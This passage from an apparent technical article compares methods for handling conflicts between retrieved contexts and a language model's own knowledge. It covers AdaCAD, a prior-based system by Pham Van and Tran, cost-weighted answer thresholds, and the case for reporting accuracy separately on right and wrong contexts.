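A natural improvement is to adjust how much to trust the context according to the size of the disagreement. AdaCAD, one of the thirteen, compares the model's predictions with and without the context and amplifies the context's influence more when they differ more. But its measure of difference is symmetric, so it can't show which prediction is wrong. On false contexts with Llama 3.1 8B, the average weight was 0.345 when the model knew the answer and 0.343 when its own answer was wrong. When the model knew the answer, AdaCAD gave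 a wrong one in 69.7% of these cases, compared with 19.9% for the single prompt, whose rate was lower mostly because it abstained in the rest. On right contexts with Llama, AdaCAD had the highest score of any method. Jin and colleagues use the same kind of measure only to detect a conflict, and choose between the context and the model's own answer by other means.

Pham Van and Tran's own system has the model write down what it knows as short notes, six times over. Notes that recur are more likely to be true, and a small trained network gives each one a confidence. The model then reports what the context says and what it knows, and a classifier estimates the probability that each candidate answer is correct. The user supplies $\pi$, and the system adjusts the candidates that came from the context. In terms of odds, $P/(1-P)$, the adjustment is

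$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times \frac{\pi/(1-\pi)}{\pi_0/(1-\pi_0)}$$

where $\pi_0$ is 0.25, the share of unaltered contexts in the main training data. Suppose that the classifier gives the context's answer a probability of 0.6, or odds of 1.5. If $\pi$ is 0.1, the odds fall to 0.5 and the probability to 0.33, so the system won't give that answer. If $\pi$ is 0.9, the probability rises to 0.98.

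Averaged over the four versions, the system scored 45.3 with Qwen and 35.0 with Llama, compared with 29.4 and 27.5 for the best existing method. It also warned readers more often. When Qwen was given wrong contexts, the single prompt gave a wrong answer without warning on 69.2% of questions, while the new system did so on 11.1%. However, the new system also raised a false alarm on 12.7% of questions with right contexts.

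The published scores suggest that the notes matter more than the prior, despite the paper's subtitle, "Knowledge Conflicts Need a Prior, Not a Rule". When half the contexts were right, the system scored about 37 with Qwen and $\pi$ correctly set to 0.5. With $\pi$ left at 0.25, it would have scored 41, the average of 64.3 and 17.9. The corresponding figures for Llama are about 23 and 27. Setting $\pi$ correctly helped most when nearly all contexts were right, raising Qwen's score from about 64 to 72 at a 99% share. Removing the notes lowered the overall score from 45.3 to 23.6. The prior may help less because the adjustment leaves the probabilities of answers from memory unchanged, which the researchers acknowledge is not exact.

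The gains disappear in several situations:

- When 99% of contexts were right, the system's lead over the best existing method was about one point, well within the margin of error. Simply following the context is nearly optimal there.
- On GRACE-QT, a set of harder question types with accurate contexts, the system and the single prompt were statistically tied. The models knew few of the answers.
- On Housing Statute QA, a set of legal questions, Qwen's own answers were wrong 60% of the time. The system scored 2.0 and the single prompt 11.4.
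- On ClashEval, where 89% of the documents contained altered facts, GenRead beat the system with Llama, −9.5 to −29.1, by ignoring the documents and often abstaining.

The researchers also used GRACE to develop the system, so they treat its scores on GRACE as an upper bound. An earlier version failed a test on two other datasets for which they had registered predictions in advance.

### What the theory assumes

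The threshold of 1/2 depends on a wrong answer costing exactly as much as a right one earns. If a wrong answer costs $c$ times as much, the system should answer only when

$$q > \frac{c}{1 + c}$$

With $c = 9$, the threshold is 0.9. A larger penalty for wrong answers also makes it much riskier to follow the context. With Qwen, the single prompt gave 76.9% correct and 6.4% wrong answers when the context was right, and 5.3% correct and 69.2% wrong answers when it was wrong. If the penalty for a wrong answer equals the gain from a right one, the prompt breaks even when 48% of contexts are right. If the penalty is five times the gain, the break-even point is 88%. A penalty of five times the gain may be far too low for medical advice.

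The user must also know $\pi$. A developer could estimate it by checking a sample of retrieved passages, but a single average can hide large differences between subjects or sources. Someone who plants false documents also chooses which questions they affect, and on those questions the share of right contexts could be close to zero.

Even a correct $\pi$ is not enough if the contexts differ in other ways. The theory assumes that right contexts look the same everywhere, and that wrong ones do too. On ClashEval, which uses passages instead of lists of facts, the classifier with Llama gave its answers an average probability of 0.49 of being correct, but only 18% were.

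The score compares every answer with the real world, so using it means assuming that the user wants the truth. We therefore can't use it to decide whether an answer should be true or faithful to a false passage.

### Reporting both kinds of score

A single average depends on how many false passages the tester happened to include. Separate scores for right and wrong contexts let readers work out the average for their own mixture. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *To Trust or Not to Trust?*, report results this way. They define situated faithfulness as the ability to answer correctly whether or not the context is correct, and measure it with accuracy on true contexts, $\text{Acc}_t$, and on false ones, $\text{Acc}_f$:

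$$SF = \frac{\text{Acc}_t + \text{Acc}_f}{2}$$

Despite its name, this metric measures factuality. A model that always repeats the context would score 100% when the context is right and 0% when it is wrong, for an average of 50%. The researchers set the ceiling for $\text{Acc}_f$ at the model's closed-book accuracy, reasoning that a wrong context can't help it answer. But GPT-4o mini exceeded that ceiling on ClashEval questions. It was right 20.0% of the time without a context and 25.3% of the time with a wrong one, using one of the researchers' prompts.

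One of their datasets, RedditQA, uses real Reddit posts that contain factual mistakes. GPT-4o mini's results on its multiple-choice questions show why both scores are useful:

| What the model received | Right context | Wrong context | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 80.7 | 80.7 | 80.7 |
| Context, with an instruction to use it | 96.0 | 12.5 | 54.3 |
| Context, with a warning that it may be wrong | 91.5 | 79.0 | 85.3 |

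The warning lowered accuracy by 4.5 points with right contexts and raised it by 66.5 points with wrong ones. By these figures, the plain instruction is better than the warning only if more than about 94% of contexts are right. The plain instruction is better than providing no context only above about 82%. Neither threshold can be calculated from the average alone, which assumes an even split of right and wrong contexts. A warning helped less on TriviaQA, where it raised accuracy with wrong contexts only from 12.3% to 48.0%, although the model could answer 81.7% of the questions without context.

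Later tests group questions in a similar way. *Regime-Aware Peer Specialization for Robust RAG under Heterogeneous Knowledge Conflicts* (2026) separates "grounding" questions, where the model should use a correct or partly relevant context, from "resistance" questions, where it should reject a false one. The paper also tests the model without passages to check that training it to handle conflicts has not damaged its existing knowledge.

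Accuracy on each kind of context still doesn't show why a model was right or wrong. Chen, Qian and colleagues (2026) found in *Does RAG Know When Retrieval Is Wrong?* that ordinary RAG answered only 15.0% of questions correctly when the context contained a common misconception. They argue that testers should also record whether each answer followed the context or the model's prior knowledge. Wrong answers and abstentions need separate counts too, because a reader who considers errors especially harmful can't work out how many there were from a combined score.

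The instruction belongs beside every one of these figures, because the same answers can score 100% under one instruction and 0% under another.
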